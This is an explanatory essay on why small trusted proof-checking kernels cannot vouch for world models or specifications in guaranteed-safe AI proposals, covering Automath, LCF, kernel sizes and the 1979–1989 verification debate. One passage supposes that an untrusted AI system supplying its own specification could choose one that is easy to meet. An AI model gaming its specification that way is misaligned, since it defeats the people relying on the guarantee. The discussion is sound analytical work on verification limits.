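# Why small trusted proof checkers do not extend to trusting world models and specifications

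## What a proof checker checks

A proof checker is a program that decides whether each step of a mathematical proof follows the rules of a logic. Proofs in journals skip steps, so someone first has to write them out in full in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar like a programming language. Most people do this with a proof assistant, a larger program that helps them build the proof and contains a checker. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used examples. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to confirm the Four-Colour Theorem and the Kepler conjecture, whose proofs rely on computer calculations too long for a person to follow.

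A checker tests a proof regardless of where it came from, so people can accept a proof from a source that nobody trusts, such as an AI system. Proposals for what is now often called guaranteed-safe AI build on this. In these proposals, an AI system would come with a proof that it meets a specification, a formal statement of what it must or must not do. The proof would hold relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A small program could check the proof, but nobody has a comparable program that checks whether the world model is accurate or whether the specification matches what people wanted.

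### Statements, proof objects and kernels

A formal statement is the exact sentence, written in a formal language, that a proof proves. Slides on Lean's website (Lean, 2026) include one about a data-compression program. In ordinary notation, the statement is that for all data *d*, all settings *ℓ* and all limits *n*, if the size of *d* is at most *n*, then decompress(compress(*d*, *ℓ*), *n*) = *d*. Definitions elsewhere fix the meaning of every word in it, including "size". A compress function that never made a file smaller could satisfy this statement, as long as the decompress function undid whatever it did.

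A proof object, or certificate, is a complete formal proof that a program can check step by step. Users of proof assistants rarely write one by hand. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) distinguishes the proof object from the script a user types, which consists of high-level commands such as "simplify" or "try induction". The assistant runs the script, and in systems like Rocq this produces a proof object, often a very large one.

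The kernel is the small part of a proof system that checks proof objects, and every accepted theorem depends on it. ammkrn's *What is the kernel?* describes Lean's kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions of Lean's logical language and check them. If the kernel is correct, bugs in the rest of the assistant can waste a user's time but cannot make the system accept a false theorem.

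A kernel is sound if it accepts only what its logic allows, and a soundness bug is a fault that lets it accept a false statement. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. It includes the kernel, the axioms of the logic, the compiler used to build the kernel, and the hardware.

### A checker with three rules

The statement A → (B → A) is a good example for showing what a proof object looks like, because it is obviously true. The arrow means "implies", and A and B stand for any statements. If A holds, then A still holds when B does too.

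Lean and Rocq treat a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. On that reading, a proof of A → (B → A) has to take a proof of A, which we can name *a*, and hand back a second function. The second function takes a proof *b* of B and has to return a proof of A. There is already one to hand, namely *a*. So the whole proof object is the function that takes *a*, then *b*, and returns *a*:

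λ(a : A). λ(b : B). a

The sign λ marks a function, and "a : A" means that *a* is a proof of A. *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (Färber, 2021) gives an even shorter example, the proof of "x implies x", which is the function that returns its input.

A checker for this fragment of logic needs three rules. As it moves through a proof, it keeps a list, called the context, of the names in scope and what each one proves.

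- The variable rule: if the context lists *x* as a proof of P, then *x* proves P.
- The function rule: if *t* proves Q once the context also contains *x* : P, then λ(x : P). t proves P → Q.
- The application rule: if *f* proves P → Q and *e* proves P, then *f e*, meaning *f* applied to *e*, proves Q.

Written as a program, the rules come to about a dozen lines:

```
infer(context, term):
    if term is a name x:
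        return what the context lists for x, or fail
    if term is λ(x : P). t:
        Q = infer(context + (x : P), t)
        return P → Q
    if term is f e:
        F = infer(context, f)
        E = infer(context, e)
        if F has the form P → Q, and P is the same as E, return Q
        otherwise fail

check(term, statement):
    accept only if infer(empty context, term) is the same as statement
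```

The outermost part of the proof above is a function with input a : A, so the checker adds a : A to the context and checks the function's body. The body is another function, with input b : B, so the checker adds b : B as well. The body of this inner function is just *a*, which the context lists as a proof of A. The inner function therefore proves B → A, and the outer one proves A → (B → A). Finally, the checker compares A → (B → A) with the claimed statement symbol by symbol, finds that they match, and accepts the proof.

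Now suppose that someone submits λ(a : A). λ(b : B). b as a proof of the same statement. The checker follows the same steps, but at the innermost point it looks up *b* and gets B. The function is therefore a valid proof of A → (B → B), but that is not the claimed statement, so the checker rejects it.

The first example never used the application rule. It comes into play when one implication feeds another, as in the proof that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C:

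λ(f : A → B). λ(g : B → C). λ(a : A). g (f a)

Here *f a* proves B, and so *g* (*f a*) proves C. The same rule blocks a familiar fallacy. "If it rains, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" do not imply that it is raining. An attempted proof would have to apply *f*, which needs a proof of A, to some *b* that proves B. The checker compares A with B, finds that they differ, and rejects the proof.

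Real kernels have more rules. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives thirteen for the central judgment of Lean's logic, including versions of these three, and treats the rules for user-defined data types separately. Some of the additional rules are easy to get wrong. Once a logic has "for every", a checker must substitute one expression for another inside a formula. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, part of the documentation for the teaching proof assistant Peano Lab, shows how this can go wrong. For example, the formula "for every y, x = y" is false in most settings, but replacing x with y without renaming anything gives "for every y, y = y", which is always true.

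### Why the source of the proof does not matter

Someone looking for a proof has to choose which rule to apply at each step and what to apply it to, so the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. With three options at each of twenty steps, there are about 3.5 billion sequences. A checker doesn't have to search, because the proof object already records every choice. It just looks up names and compares expressions. The time it takes to check a proof therefore doesn't depend on how long the proof took to find.

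The search therefore does not have to be reliable. Peano Lab's documentation calls certificates "data, not authority", so developers can add new search procedures, including learned ones, without enlarging the trusted part. According to the same page, a 2026 audit found that four defects together let a sister project, Lambda Lab, report a finished proof of Peirce's law, ((P → Q) → P) → P, which is true in every row of its truth table but cannot be proved with the three rules above. Lambda Lab had treated the search component's report of success as authoritative. Its developers fixed this by adding a separate final check, and Peano Lab adopted the design.

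Peano Lab keeps the user's original formula where the search component cannot reach it, and compares the certificate with that copy. Otherwise a faulty component could substitute an easier formula, prove it correctly, and pass the check. A checker protects against a bad proof of a given statement, so the statement must stay fixed.

Checking a proof is mechanical, but it can be slow. Real kernels also have to recognise when two different expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, are equal, which requires computation. Färber notes that checking is sure to finish only if the rules for this computation have certain properties, one being that they cannot run for ever. The time it takes can depend heavily on how the checker is written. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench run by Lean, includes a test file of about 110 kilobytes that takes the official kernel 14 seconds to check. The fastest competing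 checker processes the same file more than 11,000 times faster. Such delays are a nuisance, but they do not make a wrong proof pass.

### From Automath to the de Bruijn criterion

The idea of machine-checking proofs in this way goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began thinking about a formal checker around 1967 and devised the language Automath in 1968 (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022). *Characteristics of de Bruijn’s early proof checker Automath* calls it the first theorem prover that worked. Automath also inspired the calculus of constructions, from which the logics of Rocq and Lean descend.

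An Automath text is a "book" that grows line by line, and each new line must be correct given the lines before it. A definition line gives a name to an expression and states what that expression proves, so checking the line means checking that the one really proves the other. Geuvers and Nederpelt work through the lemma that if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C then A ⊆ C, where ⊆ means "is contained in". With *u* as the assumed proof of A ⊆ B and *v* as that of B ⊆ C, the proof object is

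λx : S. λz : (x ∈ A). v x (u x z)

Given any object *x* and a proof *z* that *x* is in A, *u* turns *z* into a proof that *x* is in B, and *v* turns that into a proof that *x* is in C. This is the same chain of implications as in the toy checker, with an *x* added.

Automath also has primitive lines, which postulate something without proof. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated the whole of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis* into Automath. The book builds the number system from a few axioms. Geuvers and Nederpelt report that the translation has more than a thousand lines, of which only 26 are primitive. A sceptical reader can read those 26 to see exactly what the book takes for granted.

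The logician Henk Barendregt later coined the name "de Bruijn criterion" in his 1997 article *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science* (Barendregt 2014; the publisher's site gives the year of online release). He worried that a complicated computer system might claim a theorem because of a software error. In the passage, as pqnelson reproduces it in *On Kernel Size*, he asks that proof objects be public and in such a form that "a reasonably simple proof-checker can verify them". He adds, "One should be able to verify the program for this proof-checker ‘by hand’."

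These are two requirements, and the second is stricter. A later formulation by Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, which Paulson quotes, requires only that a small program can check the proof independently. For Paulson, the main attraction is that a doubter can distrust everything about the supplied proof and write their own checker. They then rely on the logic and their own program, but on no one else's code.

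### Keeping theorems and throwing away proofs

Proof objects take up space. Paulson recounts that this was already a problem in 1972 for Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF, which ran on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than one megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner had the idea that the system would carry out every step of a proof but keep only the results and discard the steps.

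Milner used the programming language's type system to prevent a program from declaring a theorem without proving it. He made "theorem" a protected type whose values can be created only by a handful of trusted functions, each matching a rule of the logic. Other code can call these functions in any order, but a program that tries to create a theorem any other way will not run.

To prove the earlier example, a trusted function called *assume* first takes a statement A and returns the theorem "A, assuming A". A second, *discharge*, moves an assumption into the statement as the left side of an arrow. Applying it with B gives "B → A, assuming A", and applying it again with A gives "A → (B → A)", with no assumptions left. A third function implements the application rule. At the end, the system holds a theorem but no proof object.

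Paulson insists that the LCF approach is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, not a way of meeting it, because someone who doubts a proof gets no certificate to check and has to trust the kernel. Others use the term more loosely. In *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, a project proposal, Wiedijk counts HOL Light and Isabelle, both in the LCF tradition, among the systems that satisfy the criterion, because only a small part of each needs to be right. The looser usage reflects what the two designs have in common. Both rely on a small fraction of their code being correct, which is the trusted functions in an LCF system and the checker in a system that produces certificates.

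### How small the checkers are

Proof checkers are small only in relative terms, and the published figures for their size vary in quality. The figures in Wiedijk's proposal are rounded and old, dating from some time after 2006. For Lean, the best available numbers come from a forum thread, *Trusted codebase size* (Dvořák, 2025), in which Martin Dvořák asked how many lines one really has to trust. Floris van Doorn replied with estimates but warned that he was no great authority.

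| Checker | Approximate lines of code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peano Lab (teaching tool) | 234 | Peano Lab |
| HOL Light | 700 | Wiedijk |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | Wiedijk |
| HOL4 | 6,000 | Wiedijk |
| lean4lean, nanoda (independent Lean checkers) | 6,000–8,000, including code that only displays formulas | Dvořák |
| ProofPower | 7,000 | Wiedijk |
| Coq (now Rocq) | 14,000 | Wiedijk |
| Lean's official kernel | 20,000, with a question mark | Dvořák |

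Wiedijk also cites a rule of thumb for bugs: around two per thousand lines in production software and around 0.1 in code for space missions. At the production rate, a kernel the size of HOL Light's would have one or two bugs and one the size of Lean's about forty. At the space-mission rate, the first would have fewer than one and the second about two. These are not counts of soundness bugs, since most kernel bugs would cause a crash or the rejection of a valid proof, but they show why people care about the line count. pqnelson uses similar reasoning to set 441 lines as the most a program can have and still be a candidate for "bug free". But the calculation assumes twenty bugs per thousand lines, which would put about nine in a 441-line program, so it supports little more than the general point that shorter is better.

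Barendregt's standard is that a person can verify the program by hand. A program of 234 lines easily meets it, and one of 20,000 lines meets it only on a loose reading. Van Doorn believes that the developers of Lean's official kernel did not try to make it as small as possible. Lean relies partly on a different safeguard: several people write checkers separately, and anyone can run a proof through more than one. The Lean slides list the official C++ kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn, and argue that disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

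The Lean Kernel Arena now lists 36 entries, though several are variants of one another. Volunteers have written them in Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and x86 assembly, among other languages. The arena gives each entry 97 invalid proofs to reject and 150 valid ones to accept. The largest valid test is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, at 5.9 gigabytes. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check it, and nanoda takes 16.0.

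A kernel can itself be proved correct. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly for this purpose, and has verified parts of it. In 2006 John Harrison verified a simplified version of HOL Light's kernel. As Wiedijk explains, such a proof is limited by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Harrison could show only that if the logic is consistent, the program never accepts a proof of a falsehood. The consistency of the logic remains in the trusted base, as an assumption that can be stated in a few lines.

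### Verification and validation

A guarantee about a machine with control program C would rest on a theorem about C, a world model M and a specification S: for every course of events *w*, if M allows *w* when C is in control, then *w* satisfies S. A verifier, the kind of program described above, checks a proof of this theorem.

Suppose the world model M includes the assumption that a car's brakes slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second, and the specification S requires the car to stop within 40 metres from a speed of 20 metres per second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so under M it is at most 400/12, or about 33 metres. M therefore implies S, and any sound checker will accept a proof of this. On an icy road the deceleration may be only 2 metres per second every second, and the car then needs 100 metres to stop, so S fails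 even though the proof is correct. S also leaves out the vehicle behind, whose driver may not expect the car to stop so suddenly.

Engineers use "verification" to mean proving that a system meets its specification S within a model M. Validation is checking that M fits the world and that S says what the people who asked for it wanted. A kernel does verification, and the theorem it accepts is conditional on M and S.

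Even in pure mathematics, a kernel does not check that a definition means what its author intended. For example, the lemma that if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C then A ⊆ C remains true if someone types the definition of ⊆ backwards, so that A ⊆ B means that every element of B is in A. Its proof object becomes λx : S. λz : (x ∈ C). u x (v x z), which starts from a proof that *x* is in C and works back to A, and the checker accepts it. The lemma looks the same on the screen, so a reader would find the mistake only by looking at the definition or by noticing that the proof runs in an odd direction. Paulson uses the latter point to argue for proofs that people can read.

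He ranks wrong definitions and wrong theorem statements as the most important worry that remains after a proof has passed every check: "if they are wrong, the proofs mean nothing." He thinks mathematicians run less of this risk because the definitions they formalise are mostly ready-made. The risk is greater when someone formalises a real-world problem, since he considers the match between a formal definition and real-world constraints "inherently imprecise". He complains that computer security researchers have often set up models and protocols in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted.

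A kernel compares a proof object with a formal statement, and both are strings of symbols in the computer's memory. Trusting the world model M and the specification S in the same way would require a checker for each. A checker for M would have to compare equations with physical things such as roads and weather, and a checker for S would have to compare a formula with what somebody wanted, which in most cases nobody has written down in a formal language.

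## The theoretical argument: what makes a small check possible

The three-rule checker described earlier has the five features that allow a proof checker to be small:

1. Logicians have written down the whole standard of correctness. A step is right if it follows one of the listed rules, and otherwise it is wrong.
2. A finite object, the proof, settles the question.
3. The check is mechanical.
4. Anyone can write another checker from the published rules.
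5. The source of the proof makes no difference.

The finite object is usually compressed. Andrej Bauer explains on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) that complete derivations in the logic of a system like Rocq are too big to store. The stored file is closer to a set of instructions from which the checker can easily rebuild the derivation. *Formal proof and trust* describes a trade-off in which the checker can be small and simple if the file contains all the information needed, but must be more complicated if it has to reconstruct missing details. In both cases the checker needs only the file and the rules.

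In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), Robert Pollack asked how someone could use a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem as a reason to believe the theorem. A machine can check whether the file contains a real derivation, because that is a formal question. Pollack argued that no machine can check whether the derived formula means what people call Fermat's last theorem, because what people mean by the theorem is informal. A guarantee about a system acting in the world also depends on whether the world model is accurate, and Pollack thought that some doubt would always remain there, since "we can never completely model the world".

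### Checking a model against the world

A checker for world models would need a written standard for when a model fits the world. The standard cannot require a match in every respect, because models work by leaving things out, as the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith points out in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). A model for choosing a drug dose, for example, includes the patient's weight and ignores their taste in music. A model therefore fits if it agrees with the world in the respects that matter for its purpose, and someone would have to list all of those respects.

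Smith opens with a case in which the designers left something out of their model. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were on their way to the United States. The officials who met to assess the threat did not believe it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon, a possibility the designers had not considered. Smith argues that a formal specification and a proof would probably not have helped, because the people writing them would have used the same model, which left out the moon.

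Statistical methods can measure how well a model fits, but only in respects that somebody has chosen to measure. As Smith notes, model theory, a branch of logic, covers the relation between a description and a mathematical structure, but not the relation between that structure and the world.

No finite object can show that a world model's general claims are true either. Suppose a model includes the claim that a car on full brakes always slows by at least 8 metres per second every second. One stop in which the car slows by only 4 would refute the claim, but a thousand stops at 8 or better would not prove it, because the claim also covers the next stop, which could still be at 4.

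Mathematicians can settle claims about infinitely many cases with finite proofs because a definition fixes which cases there are. The whole numbers, for example, are defined as zero and every number reachable from zero by repeatedly adding one. So if a property holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, it holds for all whole numbers. No definition fixes which roads a car will drive on, so no such proof can cover them all.

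Refuting a model also takes some judgement, since the reading of 4 might come from a faulty sensor. If a model only gives probabilities, one surprising observation will rarely be enough to reject it. Repeated tests can put an upper bound on how often a claim fails, given assumptions about how the testers chose their cases. But a proof that uses the braking claim needs it to hold in every case, so a bound on the failure rate is not enough.

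Some of the comparison between model and world can be mechanical. Smith describes an industrial robot that models the position of a wheel on a conveyor belt, reaches for it, and uses force sensors to check whether the model was right. This tests the model in one place at one moment, and only after the robot has acted, which is acceptable if a mistake only means dropping a wheel. Simulation avoids the danger, but engineers build simulators from models, so a simulation checks the program against the model without checking whether the model fits the world. A simulator built for the Thule station in 1960 would probably have left out the moon, as the station's model did.

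Independent teams can build separate world models, as they can build separate proof checkers. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both teams may have overlooked the same thing. Two proof checkers can also share a bug, but a third person can find it by reading the code against the rules of the logic. An omission shared by two models can't be found this way, because no document lists everything a model should include.

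The source of evidence also matters, while the source of a proof does not. Pollack illustrates this with probabilistic proofs, which depend on random choices such as coin tosses and have a small, known chance of error. Someone who tosses the coin can believe the result, but someone who only sees a written record of the tosses cannot, because whoever wrote the record may have faked them. Likewise, a log of a thousand good stops in road tests is weak evidence if the testers went out only on dry days or deleted the bad results, and a reader cannot tell from the log alone whether they did.

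### Checking a specification against intent

Smith considers a program meant to split a number C into two factors, A and B. His first specification is that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably meets this specification. When a user enters 14, hoping for 2 and 7, the program returns 1 and 14. Smith adds the condition that neither A nor B may be 1, but the program could then return −1 and −14. If we require both numbers to be greater than 1, no program can meet the specification when C is 13 or any other prime, so the specification needs another clause.

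The user can see at once that 1 and 14 is the wrong answer, even though nobody wrote down a standard that ruled it out. In a small arithmetic task like this, a few rounds of correction will probably be enough. Smith's other example is a contract for a refrigerator, which specifies an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum power use and a volume. The contract omits other things the buyer wants, such as that the refrigerator be structurally sound, weigh less than a ton and not fling projectiles when someone opens the door. The temperature clause is also too strict, since any refrigerator will violate it if a customer puts a running toaster inside. Contracts between people work because both sides fill such gaps with common sense.

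Writing the intent down formally does not remove the need for a person to judge whether a formal statement says what people meant. Let S be the specification and I the formal statement of the intent. Someone could use a proof assistant to prove that S implies I, and a kernel could check the proof. But somebody still has to ask whether I says what the people meant. If they answer by writing a third statement, the same question arises about that one, and the process ends only when a person reads a statement and judges that it is right.

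De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that because the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, the transition between them "must necessarily be informal". They were surprised that anyone disputed this.

The extra rounds can still be worth doing. A person may find I easier to judge than S, for instance because I is shorter or states a consequence they have an opinion about, such as "given 14, the program returns 2 and 7". Two people can also write specifications separately and try to prove them equivalent. If the attempt fails, they have found an ambiguity or a mistake, but even if it succeeds, they may both have left out the same thing.

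A machine could also give a verdict, for example a classifier trained on pairs of English sentences and formulas, but it would not be applying written rules. With no such rules, a doubter could not write their own version from them, or read the program and see that it is right, as Barendregt wanted people to be able to do with a proof checker.

Intent can also be hard to determine when several people are involved. Smith imagines a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who writes a program that distinguishes between two volts and four volts on a wire. The technician's program can be exactly what the engineers asked for and still not be what the people wanted. If a situation arises that none of them has thought about, there is no prior intent for a specification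 to match.

A specification is right only if it matches what particular people want, so its source matters more than the source of any other part of a guarantee. If an untrusted system supplies the proof, the kernel will catch a mistake, but if the system also supplies the specification, it can choose one that is easy to meet. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis noticed a milder version of this problem among honest programmers. They argued that proving a program consistent with its specification has value only if the two were derived independently. In practice, people revise both whenever something fails, until the two agree.

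Specifications are easiest to check in mathematics. Pollack argues that a reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof and read only the formal statement, the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, and any outstanding assumptions. For Fermat's last theorem, this is about as much work as understanding the ordinary statement. He also expected mathematicians to build shared libraries of definitions, which many people would come to trust through use. Software specifications are harder to check. De Millo and colleagues mention that the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and that specifications for compilers and operating systems fill volumes that no one believes to be complete. Reading a specification that is nearly as long as the program is not a small task.

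### Zave and Jackson's formula

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with finding out what a system should do. In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which gives a formula that helps to separate these problems:

K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. K is domain knowledge, meaning statements about the environment that are true whatever the machine does. According to *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), the requirement R is a condition on the environment, and the specification S contains enough for someone to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

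"Specification" has a narrower meaning for Jackson than in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI. Their specification is closer to his requirement R, and their world model corresponds to his domain knowledge K. Here, "the machine specification" means Jackson's S.

The earlier braking example can be split up in this way. The car is again travelling at 20 metres per second, and this time its sensor detects a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. The three parts might be:

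- R: the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.
- S: as soon as the sensor signals an obstacle, the controller applies full braking and keeps it on until the car stops.
- K: the sensor signals every obstacle at 30 metres, and full braking slows the car by at least 8 metres per second every second, starting immediately.

By the same calculation as before, the car stops within 400/16 = 25 metres. Since 25 is less than 30, R follows from K and S, and a kernel will accept a proof of this.

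On a wet road, the car may slow by only 4 metres per second every second. If a car starts at speed *u* and slows at a constant rate *a*, its speed *v* after a distance *x* satisfies *v*² = *u*² − 2*ax*. Starting at 20 metres per second, the car needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop. After 30 metres, *v*² is 400 − 240 = 160, so the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 metres per second, or 45 kilometres per hour. As with the icy road earlier, K is false but the theorem is still valid, so a kernel would still accept its proof.

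| Part of the guarantee | In the example | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| R follows from K and S | The calculation that gives 25 metres | A kernel checks a proof |
| K and S do not contradict each other | Some possible stop satisfies both | A kernel checks a proof |
| The machine meets S | The controller brakes when signalled | A kernel checks a proof about the program, given a model of the hardware |
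| K is true | The brakes achieve 8 | Measurement and engineering judgement |
| R is what people want | The car should stop in its lane | The people concerned judge it |
| The basic terms refer to the right things | What counts as an "obstacle" | The people concerned judge it |

K and S must be consistent, which is easy to overlook. If K includes the claims that the brakes always achieve 8 and that they achieve at most 5 in the rain, and it also includes a case of rain, then every statement follows from it, including that the car stops within a metre, and a kernel would accept the proof. Proving that at least one course of events satisfies both K and S rules this out.

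Basic terms can't be defined formally and have to be described in ordinary words. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions taken from Zave and Jackson's paper, distinguishes a definition, which explains a formal term using other terms, from a designation, which informally describes what a basic term means in the environment. Somebody has to decide whether "obstacle" includes a plastic bag, or a child lying in the road, and write that down in the designation. A proof uses only the symbol, so it would work the same way whatever they decided. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), calls K, S ⊢ R the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula", but proving it is verification. Validation is checking K, R and the designations.

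K does not have to be exactly true. The logician Jon Barwise observes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that if the assumptions are close to the truth and the world is "continuous enough", the conclusions will be close to the truth too. In the example, 30 metres is enough for any deceleration down to about 6.7, so K can overstate the brakes by a fair amount and the car will still stop in time. But the margin runs out quickly. At a deceleration of 6, the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second, nearly a third of its original speed.

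A missing factor can do as much damage as a wrong number. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow. Even on a dry road, it needs 35 metres in total to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 8.9 metres per second. A reader cannot tell from the formula that K should have included a delay.

Engineers can make K more cautious. If they assume a deceleration of 4, the proof requires a gap of 50 metres, and the guarantee holds in both the wet and dry conditions above. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI also rely on cautious models. But at a deceleration of 1, which is possible on ice, the required gap would be 200 metres, and a specification that always required it would make the car nearly useless in traffic. Someone still has to judge how bad a road the model should allow for.

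### The dispute over program verification, 1979 to 1989

Computer scientists argued about these limits in the 1970s and 1980s, while debating whether anyone could prove ordinary programs correct. John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traced the idea of such proofs to small examples by Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann.

In their main argument, De Millo and his co-authors wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to each other, generalise it and use it. This takes time. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Proofs about programs, they argued, cannot earn trust in this way because they are so long and dull that nobody will read them. The three also thought that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, and predicted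 that for real programs the verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

Later work has undercut this part of the paper. Teams have since proved the core of a C compiler (CompCert) and an operating-system kernel (seL4) correct with respect to their specifications, and proof-checking kernels check such proofs without anyone reading them. Richard Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when the computer scientist Harry Lewis chose the paper for a collection of 46 classics, a colleague of Lewis's complained of its "polemical overreach". Pollack agreed with the paper that mathematicians' confidence depends on a social process, but replied that people can apply that process to the checker. They can read a small checker, discuss it, rewrite it and run it on many proofs, which gives them reason to believe a proof that none of them could read.

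"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" also raises objections that do not depend on whether anyone reads the proofs. It argues that if the verifier did print "VERIFIED", the programmer would know that the program was formally correct, but not how reliable or safe it was, or what would happen outside its working limits. It also warns that people who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards. It quotes the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, who had made no special provision for handling errors because "Runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs."

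Smith wrote his paper for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war, where people worried about computers that would launch missiles within seconds. He wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof shows that two formal descriptions, a program and a specification, are compatible. He thought the work was useful, because trying to construct a proof forces people to spell out their model, and they often find mistakes on the way. But he saw a proof as at best extra insurance on top of experience with the system in use. The American missile-defence programme of the time was expected to need at least ten million lines of code, and nobody would be able to test it in a real war.

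The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about, but a running program causes physical events, and our knowledge of physical events is always uncertain. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform "is not even a theoretical possibility".

The response was heated. The bibliography by William Rapaport (2007), in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, lists fourteen letters and one article about it in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal that had published Fetzer, in 1989 alone. Barwise reports that some of them accused the editor of publishing an "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous article". He also sets out the more thoughtful replies:

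- William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the mathematical function it stands for. But they thought the gap small enough to ignore, and argued that anyone who denied a useful connection between the two would have to deny that physical science is possible. For them, verification was a way to make very accurate predictions, like those of a science.
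- John Dobson and Brian Randell found fault with both sides. Advocates had oversold verification, while Fetzer had asked too much of it. They wrote that the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly "can never be proven, only falsified", and that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error cannot occur.

Much of the dispute was over what a proof is about. Barwise thought that both sides had sometimes confused a mathematical model with the thing it models. A proof about a model of a computer can be as certain as any other mathematics, but its value for the real computer depends on how well the model fits, as in the rest of applied mathematics. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, later argued in *Fetzer* (2019) against the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, he wrote, and every program, even one running on real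 hardware, meets a specification that is true in all circumstances. This refutes the literal claim, but only by using a specification that requires nothing of the program. In a later online exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

Discussions of a program can easily leave out its surroundings, as one misquotation shows. Barwise had quoted a famous passage by C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, saying that all the consequences of executing a program can be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Barwise had omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that an ellipsis had been lost in editing. He added that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and that Hoare's claim holds only for the model.

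Avra Cohn had signed one of the letters against Fetzer, together with Paulson and Michael Gordon. In the same year she published "The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification", based on her work using the proof assistant HOL to prove results about the design of Viper, a microprocessor that British defence researchers had developed for safety-critical uses. She stressed that such proofs relate one formal description of a chip to another, and do not cover the physical chip or what its designers had in mind. So although she thought Fetzer was wrong about verification in general, she agreed with him that proofs about a device apply only to its description.

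In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) lists assumptions that people who verify software normally make, such as a working compiler, intact hardware and unbreakable encryption. Each "needs to be addressed somehow", he writes, though not necessarily by proof. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher who signed a letter against Fetzer's article, has since made a stronger claim. In a column that egdaylight quotes on a blog, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, most of the danger lies in the requirements, which a kernel does not check.

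### Is the difference only one of degree?

Trusting a kernel also means trusting the hardware it runs on and the axioms of its logic. One could therefore argue that people trust kernels only because they have worked so far, and that world models differ only in having a shorter track record.

Pollack accepts much of this. He hoped to show that believing a machine-checked proof raises no philosophical problems beyond those of believing an ordinary one, but concluded that he had not quite succeeded. Trust in the machine rests partly on physics, which is empirical knowledge. A proof that the machine works correctly would not help, because it would be so long that another machine would have to check it. The kernel also has a small problem of intent, since someone has to judge whether its written rules capture what people mean by valid reasoning.

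Still, the assumption about hardware is much more limited than the assumptions in a world model. It concerns one finished computation, which anyone can repeat on a different machine with a different compiler. Pollack finds it "incredible" that independent platforms would make the same mistake. To let a false theorem through, a hardware fault would have to turn a rejection into an acceptance without causing a crash or other obvious trouble. A world model has to be right about situations that have not happened yet, and something as ordinary as rain can make it wrong.

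People can also reuse their trust in a kernel. The axioms and rules are short and stay the same from one proof to the next, so thousands of people can examine them once and rely on them for every later theorem. A new control system needs a new model and a new specification, and a good record for one car on one set of roads is weak evidence about a medical device. The 1998 mailing-list post *computer proofs* defended small proof checkers on similar grounds: "I am not claiming 'absolute certainty' here, I'm comparing complexities."

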